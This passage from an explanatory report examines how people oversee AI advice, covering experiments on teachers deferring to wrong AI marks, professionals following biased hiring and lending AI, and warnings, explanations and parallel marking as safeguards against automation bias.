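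These objections do not defeat Zerilli and colleagues' strongest point, that it would be unreasonable to demand a complete causal account of every AI mark when nobody expects one from an examiner. Maclure's argument does not rule out AI either, because a board can check software too. The remaining question is whether checks designed for people also catch the errors of machines.

A good reason to demand more of the machine is the number of scripts it marks, which has little to do with how minds work. An examiner with an odd dislike of short sentences may mark 300 scripts out of 100,000, and colleagues marking the rest will not share it. A single engine with the same fault would apply it to all 100,000. Newton, whose work Williamson draws on, observes that the public tolerates random marking errors more readily than systematic ones, because a biased exam fails to distribute opportunities by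 merit.

The same uniformity makes software easier to test. Overnight, a board can have an engine mark 10,000 essays twice, once as written and once with the long sentences split into short ones, and compare the marks. An examiner could never do this, because they would get tired and recognise the essays. A board that runs such tests and publishes the results might well know more about how its engine tends to mark than about how its examiners do, even if it can't explain individual marks.

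## An experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers who checked wrong grades

Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker protects students only if the person involved corrects the machine's wrong marks. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers do this. They showed teachers in Greece a student's exercise with an obviously wrong mark and told them it came from either a colleague or an algorithm. When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they were told it came from the algorithm. But they also left much of the error in place when they were told it came from a colleague.

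### One wrong mark, two possible sources

The researchers invited teachers through official school mailing lists and regional school boards, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Each of the 1,339 teachers saw one exercise in their own field, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. The exercise had five answers and a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list beside it labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the student deserved.

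A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of four versions. Each correct answer was worth two points, so a 5 was impossible. In the two harsh versions, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was three points too low. In the two lenient versions, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was three points too high. The two versions of each kind differed only in whether a colleague or an algorithmic grading system had supposedly given the 5. A teacher who counted the correct answers would have noticed the mistake at once.

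The researchers measured how far each teacher ended up from the fair mark, and called this distance the grading fairness gap:

Gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

Suppose two teachers, Eleni and Nikos, both get a harsh version. Eleni raises the mark to 7, so her gap is |7 − 8| = 1. Nikos leaves it at 5, so his gap is |5 − 8| = 3. A teacher who gave a 9 would have the same gap as Eleni, because the measure ignores the direction of the error.

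### How much of the error the teachers left in place

| Version | Average gap with a colleague's mark | Average gap with an algorithm's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The adjusted difference accounts for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics. For harsh marks, it is 22% of the gap under the colleague label, and most reports of the study give this figure. The unadjusted difference is only 0.20 points, or 14%. Both figures are reasonable estimates because the researchers assigned the labels at random, and both fall well within the confidence interval.

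If every teacher had either fully corrected the harsh mark or left it at 5, gaps of this size would mean that 46% left a colleague's mark unchanged and 53% left the algorithm's. But many teachers may have chosen a mark in between, as Eleni did.

The comparison also helps to separate anchoring from automation bias. Most of the harsh gap was present when teachers believed that a colleague had made the mistake, and the algorithm label added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. A school that replaced its AI with a human first marker would therefore still have most of the problem if it showed teachers that person's marks.

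It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from anchoring, because no group of teachers marked the exercise without a suggested mark. Some would probably have departed from the fair mark anyway. In their comments, teachers wrote that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances, and one asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. A teacher who gives a weak student 4 instead of 2 as encouragement has a gap of 2 without having deferred to the suggested mark. This may partly explain why the gaps were larger in the lenient versions. Kindness is less likely to explain giving much less than 8 to a student with four correct answers out of five. The researchers conclude that the suggested marks anchored teachers strongly.

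The label made no detectable difference for lenient marks, but it may still matter there, because the confidence interval includes an increase of 0.30 points, the same as for harsh marks. In a combined analysis of all four versions, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad, because the experiment found this only for marks that were too low.

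The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The public entry, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a plan for 600 teachers in two groups and a measure of how close their marks were to the first marker's. Measuring the distance from the fair mark instead changes little. For any mark between 5 and 8, the distances from 5 and from 8 add up to 3, so a teacher who is closer to one is further from the other. The division into harsh and lenient versions matters more, because the main finding depends on it and the public entry doesn't mention it. But part of the entry is not public, so the researchers may have planned the division from the start.

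### Did teachers think the strict algorithm was competent?

After entering their marks, the teachers rated the first marker's ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions, and their own understanding of the reasoning behind the mark. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect each rating accounted for. For example, if the AI label raised the ability rating by one point, and each extra point was associated with a 0.2-point larger gap, perceived ability would account for 0.2 points of the effect.

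In the harsh versions, the researchers attributed 0.22 of the 0.30 points to perceived ability and 0.14 to perceived responsibility. The two figures add up to more than 0.30 because the researchers analysed each rating separately, and teachers who considered a marker able often considered it responsible too. Their explanation, as Megalokonomou put it in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that when an algorithm is "being strict, people read that as competence."

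The ratings fit this explanation badly. Teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient versions. The gap was smaller in the harsh versions, but that doesn't explain why teachers deferred to the algorithm more. They rated the algorithm about the same whether it was harsh or lenient but rated the colleague differently, so the gap seems to have narrowed because they thought less of a harsh colleague. Perhaps they saw a colleague's harshness as an injustice to put right and an algorithm's as normal for a machine, but the experiment did not test this.

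Even if the ratings fitted the explanation, the mediation analysis would be only suggestive, as the researchers acknowledge. They randomised the label but not the teachers' opinions, and they asked for those opinions after the teachers had marked. Nikos might have left the 5 because he was in a hurry and then rated the algorithm as competent to justify himself, in which case his decision would have caused the rating. To test the explanation properly, researchers could give randomly chosen teachers evidence that the algorithm is accurate and see whether they correct it less.

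The teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade, but this did not protect students from wrong grades. Megalokonomou concludes in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The Polish job centre clerks were also critical of their software but rarely overrode it.

### Younger and more confident teachers

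The AI label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who considered themselves good with technology (0.49). The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers and those less confident with technology. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that the people promoting AI in schools may therefore be the least likely to catch its errors.

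The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the groups hardly differ. Suppose the effect is 0.46 ± 0.25 among younger teachers and 0.15 ± 0.35 among older ones. Only the younger group's effect is clearly above zero, but the difference between the groups is 0.31 ± 0.43, which could easily be chance. Goulas and colleagues urge caution because the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age. They also compared many kinds of teachers, which makes a chance finding more likely. Teachers rated their own skill with technology, and half gave themselves 4 or more on a scale from −5 to 5, so this measure may reflect confidence more than skill. The results are a good reason not to assume that enthusiasts make better reviewers, but they are too weak to justify picking reviewers by age.

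### What might differ in real marking

The teachers had almost everything that Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight. They could change the mark, they knew which answers were correct, and they had little reason to be tired because the survey took only about seven minutes. Their final marks were still far from the fair mark. A marker of real essays has no list of correct answers, so more of the error would probably remain, whether or not the original mark was attributed to AI. The AI label might also matter more, but this is less certain. Teachers might rely on the algorithm when the right mark is unclear, or they might realise that they have to judge for themselves.

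Each teacher marked only one exercise, so none could learn how reliable the algorithm was. A teacher who found several absurd marks among the first dozen scripts would soon start checking everything. But if most marks are roughly right, a teacher's attention is likely to fade, so the effect would probably grow over a long day.

The survey may have overstated the effect, because no student's future depended on the answers and many teachers would take more care over a real exam. However, an employer can make it harder to disagree with the machine. If teachers had to justify every change in writing, as the Polish clerks did, they might leave more errors in place than they did in the survey.

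The researchers, rather than an AI system, chose the 5. They used ChatGPT-4o to check that their errors resembled those of a real AI grader. A real system might add an explanation or a confidence score, which could make teachers more or less critical. Its errors would also usually be smaller than three points out of ten, which would make them harder to notice but less harmful.

The experiment found extra deference only to harsh marks, so the direction of real AI errors matters too. Recent language models often mark too leniently. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent marked handwritten university exams and gave on average 0.68 marks more than the human marker, even though it had detailed mark schemes. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports a similar tendency in ChatGPT's marks for 50 bioscience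 essays. But ThePrint reports that AI systems gave lower marks than examiners did to essays the examiners had marked at around 75 out of 100. If this pattern is common, harsh errors are rarer than lenient ones but mainly affect strong students, like the one in the experiment who deserved an 8.

The participating teachers were older than Greek teachers in general (49 on average, compared with 40), and a larger share of them had a doctorate. If the subgroup results are real, the participants' age would make the measured effect smaller than it would be among all Greek teachers, and their education would make it larger.

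### When a suggested mark makes people more accurate

Every suggested mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so following it could only do harm. In practice, many suggestions are right. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), novice and expert markers saw an AI's scores and explanations for essays. With these, the experts' agreement with the reference marks (QWK) rose from 0.71 to 0.77, above the AI's own 0.73. The novices improved to 0.66, which was not significantly different from the experts' unaided 0.71. It was still lower than the AI's result, so the novices might have done better by copying its marks.

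People can be more accurate on average and still miss the machine's errors. Suppose an AI gives the right mark to 95 essays out of 100 and is three points off on the other five. A marker who copies every mark has an average error of 0.15 points. A careful marker who works alone and is one point off on 30 essays has an average error of 0.30 points. The first marker does better on average but lets through all five of the worst errors. An exam board that wants to know whether its reviewers protect students from such errors has to count them separately.

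A number that isn't a mark can also influence marks. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to assess the same Chinese course paper. Each teacher also received a made-up report from software that supposedly detects AI-written text. Teachers whose report said 87% of the text was AI-written marked the paper lower than those whose report said 7%, and rated its language and logical structure as worse. Suspected AI use is a reason to doubt a paper's originality, but who wrote the paper doesn't affect how logical its argument is. The study used only one paper and two extreme percentages, so it reveals little about how teachers would react to a figure of 40%.

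Two further trials could fill the largest gaps in the Greek experiment. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have about 1,500 teachers mark several short pieces of work with no AI, with an AI's suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and a one-sentence reason. The group without AI would show how far teachers depart from the fair mark on their own. Some suggestions would be right and others wrong, so the trial could show whether a reason helps teachers tell right suggestions from wrong ones or just makes them accept more of both. Data collection was due to end in November 2025, but the registry lists no results.

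In the other trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned to recruit 3,000 teachers to mark real handwritten scripts. A third would work without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant set up to be either fair or harsh. The researchers would also vary the student's name to test whether AI reduces or increases prejudice. The trial has no lenient assistant, so it can't confirm that teachers treat harsh and lenient AI differently. It was due to end in July 2026, and its registry entry has no results either.

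### Marking in parallel

In the Ofqual working paper, Williamson observes that marking in parallel, as ETS does, can avoid anchoring. The AI and a person mark the same work separately, and a large discrepancy triggers a review. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) likewise recommends using a GPT model as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies.

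In the Greek exercise, Eleni would see the list of correct answers but not the 5, and would probably give the student 8. If the school allowed a difference of one point, the three-point difference would trigger a review. This is safer than showing Eleni the 5 after she has entered her own mark and letting her change it. If she could change it, she might lower her 8 to a 7, out of doubt or to avoid an argument, and nobody else would look at the work.

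But anchoring can return at the review stage. A reviewer who sees an 8 and a 5 may compromise on 6.5, even though the student deserves an 8. Williamson notes that reviewers must be confident in weighing the merits and likely risks of human and AI marks. They would be better able to do this if they first marked the work themselves without seeing either mark.

The AI should not see the human's mark either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), language models scored answers from 0 to 5, sometimes with an earlier score that the researchers had chosen at random. The models' scores shifted when they saw an earlier score, though part of the shift may have come from other details shown with it, such as the number of the attempt. Still, a school that pastes a teacher's mark into the prompt can't treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation.

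Parallel marking saves money only compared with having two people mark everything. If two people mark each of 10,000 scripts, they do 20,000 readings, plus reviews. If an AI replaces one of them and 12% of scripts need a review, people do 11,200 readings. That is more than the 10,000 needed with one human marker and no AI, so the AI improves quality but adds a little human work. To reduce that work, a board has to let the AI mark some scripts alone, which Ofqual's current rules don't allow.

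Where the rules allow it, a board could reserve parallel marking for students near a grade boundary, much as Texas does with its automatic rescoring. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* recommends against letting AI replace the instructor for these students. The AI's marks in that study were slightly high, so unlike Texas, the board would need to check students just above a boundary as well as those just below it.

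## Experiments with officials and professionals who receive AI advice

Greek teachers corrected overly harsh marks less fully when they thought an algorithm had given the marks. Experiments outside schools have had more varied results. Some people followed wrong advice that they could easily have rejected, while others ignored good advice that would have earned them money. Explanations and warnings, two of the most popular remedies researchers have tested, have sometimes made very little difference.

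### Advice that matches what people already believe

In 2023, public administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In all three experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

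In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it did not differ significantly between predictions from the algorithm and those from the expert. They did not find it in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect the scandal had made civil servants more alert. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and officials in other countries may not have had a similar reminder.

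Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, had Dutch police officers use a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition. The researchers think this tendency may protect against faulty AI, but that it also seriously limits how far fair AI can be expected to correct human biases.

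The safeguard can also prevent good advice from improving decisions. Suppose an officer has to choose between two districts to patrol. The officer's intuition is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the officer follows the AI only when it agrees with them, they always keep their first choice and are still right 70% of the time, though perhaps more confident. They would also reject the AI's recommendation in 38% of cases (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8). A manager who saw that override rate might conclude that the officer was reviewing the advice critically, even though the advice had never affected a decision.

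### Recruiters and lenders advised by a fair or a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 other people to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes to simulate work. They also took part in a simulated loan, in which they received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and decided how much to send back to the lender.

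Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. They saw the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower had sent back more money.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI trained on all six characteristics, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI trained without gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, for example with two plus signs beside "Male" and two minus signs beside "Female".

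The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either much. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

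Yet the discriminatory generic AI changed which applicants were at a disadvantage. Professionals who decided without AI favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

An AI can have this effect even if its advice rarely changes a decision. Suppose recruiters choose between a man and a woman with equal qualifications 1,000 times and, without AI, choose the woman 520 times. An AI then recommends the man every time but changes only 40 decisions, or 4%. The recruiters now choose the woman 480 times, so the advantage has moved from women to men. A manager who checked a few decisions for signs of blind trust would probably find nothing wrong, because the discrimination is visible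 only in the decisions as a whole, as it was at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency.

Before the professionals made their choices, the researchers asked them which applicants they favoured, and 60% preferred Germans. Professionals who preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, and this effect was equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Removing gender and nationality from the software therefore did not reduce the influence of its users' prejudices.

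The experiment gave the professionals a financial reason to tolerate discrimination. In the researchers' tests, the generic AI predicted applicants' performance correctly about 91% of the time and the fair AI about 85%, but both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. Real employers also reward performance, so this incentive is fairly realistic. The 13 participants whom the researchers interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they could reject the AI's advice and see what was wrong with it, but their intentions did not fit the role of protecting applicants.

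In the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) recommend that organisations monitor people's AI-assisted decisions for bias, as well as testing the AI itself. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases.

### Military cadets and civilians who identified aircraft

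In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were also at most 25 years old and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

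When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, civilians switched to its answer in 18.2% of cases (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and cadets in 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%), after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the AI or analyst as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training, but the description made virtually no difference to civilians.

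Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training may explain these results. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the civilians, who did hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers. A person who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's, so it may have been sensible for the civilians to switch. Kahn and colleagues also adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. They also surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had much more experience with AI.

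The study's evidence on the opposite error, rejecting good advice, seems much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report nearly the same rate for both groups, 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians'. But the cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half, or roughly 258. Since 44.4% of 516 rounds is 229, the cadets would have to have rejected about 89% of the good advice they received. More likely, the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

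### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The easiest way to raise awareness is a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings on students and online participants. The participants imagined that they were doctors and looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. They diagnosed a fictitious disease according to which colour was more common. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, all of which had 60% of their cells in one colour and 40% in the other.

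The table gives the share of those ten pictures that participants diagnosed wrongly:

| Experiment | AI without a warning | AI with a warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 29% | 13% | not tested |
| 2 (198 online participants) | 30% | 17% | not tested |
| 3 (243 online participants) | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the first experiment, the warned group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Another group read that 80% were correct, which is the same information, and misdiagnosed 20% of the pictures. The gap between these two groups could be due to chance. The other experiments used a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. It helped in the second experiment, but in the third its effect was small and not statistically significant.

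Only the third experiment included a group that worked without AI, which made it possible to measure how much harm the wrong advice did. Participants without AI misdiagnosed 4% of the pictures, while those who had AI advice and a warning misdiagnosed 32%. The warning therefore removed at most a small part of the harm, even though the task was so easy that people hardly needed help.

More than 80% of the participants who used the AI in the third experiment said afterwards that they had noticed it making mistakes. On average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%, but they still followed its advice on many of the pictures it got wrong. Awareness that the AI can be wrong, which the AI Act asks for, was clearly not enough to prevent this.

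Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and had everyone diagnose another 25 pictures. People who had used the AI without a warning still made mistakes 24% of the time on the type of picture it had got wrong, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used it. Some participants had evidently learned the AI's error. This is a problem for any organisation that checks its software against the judgement of its own staff. For example, examiners who have worked with an exam board's marking engine for months may agree with it on a test sample partly because they have adopted its mistakes.

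A warning is very easy to add, and in the first experiment it did not make participants reject more of the correct advice. However, Vicente and Matute mention research by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals received an accurate and specific warning but still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

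### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about what to compare. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert, whereas Vicente and Matute's third experiment compared people with and without AI. Suppose 40 out of 100 people follow a wrong recommendation whether they think it comes from an algorithm or a human expert, but only 5 would make the same mistake without advice. The first comparison would show no automation bias, while the second would show that the AI caused 35 additional errors. Both results would be correct, but an agency choosing between software and a human adviser needs the first comparison, and an agency deciding whether to show its staff any advice needs the second.

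*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 evaluations of AI systems that help people analyse data. The evaluations contradict each other on whether experts in a field show automation bias, even when the AI has the same role, suggesting a single option that the expert can accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute many such contradictions to poorly described tasks, a lack of realistic context and too little testing with the systems' intended users.

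They also find that people who know a field well rely less on explanations of individual recommendations, because they can judge the underlying data themselves. A doctor, for example, may be able to choose a treatment from the patient's test results. If this ability is what helps experts catch errors, job titles are a poor way to predict who will catch them. An experienced recruiter may be good at interviewing people but have no special ability to predict how many sums a stranger will solve in five minutes.

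Incentives can either increase or reduce people's reliance on AI advice. The recruiters and bankers were paid for choosing well but still ignored much of the advice that would have increased their pay. They also received no feedback on whether their choices were right, so they could not learn how good the AI was. Interview participants complained about this. Such feedback is also commonly missing in public agencies, where an official who rejects an application may never find out what would have happened if they had approved it.

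Whether deferring to an AI is a mistake depends partly on how difficult the task is. Following an AI with a good record may be sensible for someone who can't tell two aircraft apart, but not for someone who can see that most of the cells are dark. Vicente and Matute's results show that people can be misled even on an easy task, so an agency should not assume that its staff will catch obvious errors.

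When people see the advice may also matter. The cadets and civilians committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while Vicente and Matute's participants saw the picture and the recommendation together. The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 18% of cases, compared with error rates of around 30% among Vicente and Matute's participants who received no warning. The tasks were too different to attribute this gap to timing, so researchers would need to test both arrangements on the same task.

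### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Early research on explanations was disappointing. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can make any answer look well founded, and busy people may trust an answer because it comes with an explanation, without checking what the explanation says.

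In a more encouraging 2023 study, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with the help of an AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. If the AI suggests an exit and draws the route to it, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In a simple maze, the person could find the exit just as quickly without the drawing.

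The same principle applies to office work. Suppose software recommends rejecting a housing benefit application because the applicant earns too much. If the software highlights the payslip figure it used, an official can see within seconds that it treated a yearly income as monthly. If it reports only that income contributed 60% to the recommendation, the official knows which factor mattered but still has to search the file to check the figure.

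In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians in the United States diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, and by 9.1 points when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so the study did not show that the explanations protected clinicians from the AI's errors.

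The more recent evidence is still inconclusive. The evaluations that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed found conflicting effects for several kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals led people to spend more time considering a recommendation in some evaluations but only added to their mental workload in others. Model cards, which describe a model's training data and known biases, reduced automation bias in one study but had no effect in others. Users overloaded with information may accept whatever the AI recommends or stop using it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, according to which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

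Selten and colleagues found that explanations had no effect on the police officers' trust in recommendations. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, everyone who received AI advice also saw an explanation, so the results cannot show whether explanations helped, but they do show that a clear explanation can fail to stop discrimination. The screen displayed two minus signs beside the applicant's gender, so the recruiters could see that the AI was treating women unfairly, but they had no rule telling them what to do about it. An employer could have instructed them to disregard any grade that depended on gender or, better still, not given them such grades at all.

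### Deciding first, training, accountability and planted errors

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer is one of the better supported ways to reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that this and other ways of making people think reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Deciding first may also make people reluctant to give up their answer when the AI is right.

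Having officials decide before they see the AI's advice also takes more time. Suppose an official needs 12 minutes to decide a case alone and 5 minutes to review an AI's recommendation. For 1,000 cases, reviewing takes about 83 hours and deciding first takes at least 200. The agency would lose all the time the AI was supposed to save. It could still have officials decide first in the cases where an error would do the most harm, or in a random sample used to measure how much the AI's advice normally influences them.

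The cadets' results suggest that training may help, but they do not test its effect, because Kahn and colleagues could not randomly assign people to attend West Point. Besides their training, the cadets differed from the civilians in skill and in their interest in military technology. A better test would train a random half of a group of officials and, some months later, count how many wrong recommendations each half accepts. The delay is important because people may be careful for a week after a course and then return to their old habits.

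Accountability can discourage or encourage deference to AI advice, depending on what people have to answer for. In a laboratory study in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people showed less automation bias if they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The Polish job centre clerks had to justify only their disagreements with the computer, so agreeing was always safer. An agency could correct this imbalance by asking officials for a short justification in a random sample of cases, including those in which they agreed with the AI.

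Planting errors among the real cases is another way to keep people alert, although the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In some research summarised by Vicente and Matute, people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less afterwards. Vicente and Matute therefore kept the AI's mistakes out of the first ten pictures in their own experiments. However, seeing early mistakes can also make people reject good advice.

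If an agency adds 50 cases with planted errors to 1,000 real ones, its officials need about four more hours at 5 minutes per case, compared with 117 more hours if everyone decides before seeing the AI's advice. The agency must make sure that the planted recommendations never take effect, and it should tell officials that they exist, though not necessarily where they are. Unlike a warning, planting errors also measures how many errors officials catch.

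### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

An official who reviews an AI's recommendations can make more accurate decisions than the official would alone, but less accurate ones than the AI would alone. Suppose an official has to approve or refuse 1,000 applications for housing benefit. The official would decide 800 correctly alone, and the AI would decide 900 correctly. When reviewing the AI's recommendations, the official wrongly changes 45 of the 900 correct ones and corrects 20 of the 100 wrong ones. The result is 875 correct decisions (900 − 45 + 20), which is 75 more than the official would make alone and 25 fewer than the AI would.

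In general, if *a* is the AI's accuracy, *w* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes, and *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, the accuracy of the two together is:

a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

The reviewer improves on the AI only if they correct more errors than they add, that is, if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × w. With these figures, the official would have to correct more than 45 of the AI's 100 errors. That should be possible for someone who decides 80% of cases correctly alone. If the official's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have got about 80 of those 100 cases right without advice, so seeing the AI's answer led them to get about 60 more of them wrong.

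The task becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right about 980 of 1,000 applications and the official still wrongly changes 5% of those, the official adds 49 errors, which is more than the 20 AI errors that a perfect reviewer could correct. An agency that upgrades its software therefore also has to teach its staff to intervene less often, or the review may do more harm than before.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much results typically vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Vicente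 and Matute note that, in the same analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together tended to be more accurate than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. AI systems have improved a great deal since these experiments, so a human reviewer probably lowers average accuracy on more tasks today.

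People who are more accurate than an AI do not always benefit from its advice, though. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the AI misdiagnosed 10 of the 60 pictures. Based on their error rates, people without AI misdiagnosed about 2, and people with AI and a warning misdiagnosed about 4. The advice therefore roughly doubled participants' errors, even though they corrected most of the AI's mistakes. A manager might take those corrections as proof that the review was working.

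A reviewer can be worth having even if average accuracy falls, because some errors do more harm than others. In the housing benefit example, the official corrected 20 errors and added 45. If the 20 were families the AI would have wrongly refused rent money, and the 45 were people who received small payments they were not entitled to, the agency may reasonably prefer the official's 875 correct decisions to the AI's 900. If the official mostly turned correct approvals into refusals, the review would be harmful. An agency can tell which is happening only if it records wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

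## AI-assisted marking in British universities

British universities mark their own students' work, and Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker does not cover degrees, so each university decides how much marking to give to software. The workload makes AI marking tempting. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) calculates that a lecturer who sets 50 students a 1,500-word essay and gives each 200 words of feedback must read and write 85,000 words in total, almost the length of Orwell's *1984*. The usual proposal is for AI to do a first pass and the lecturer to check it. But a thorough check takes most of the time the AI is meant to save, and a quick one may not legally count as human involvement.

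### The human check in the Jisc pilot

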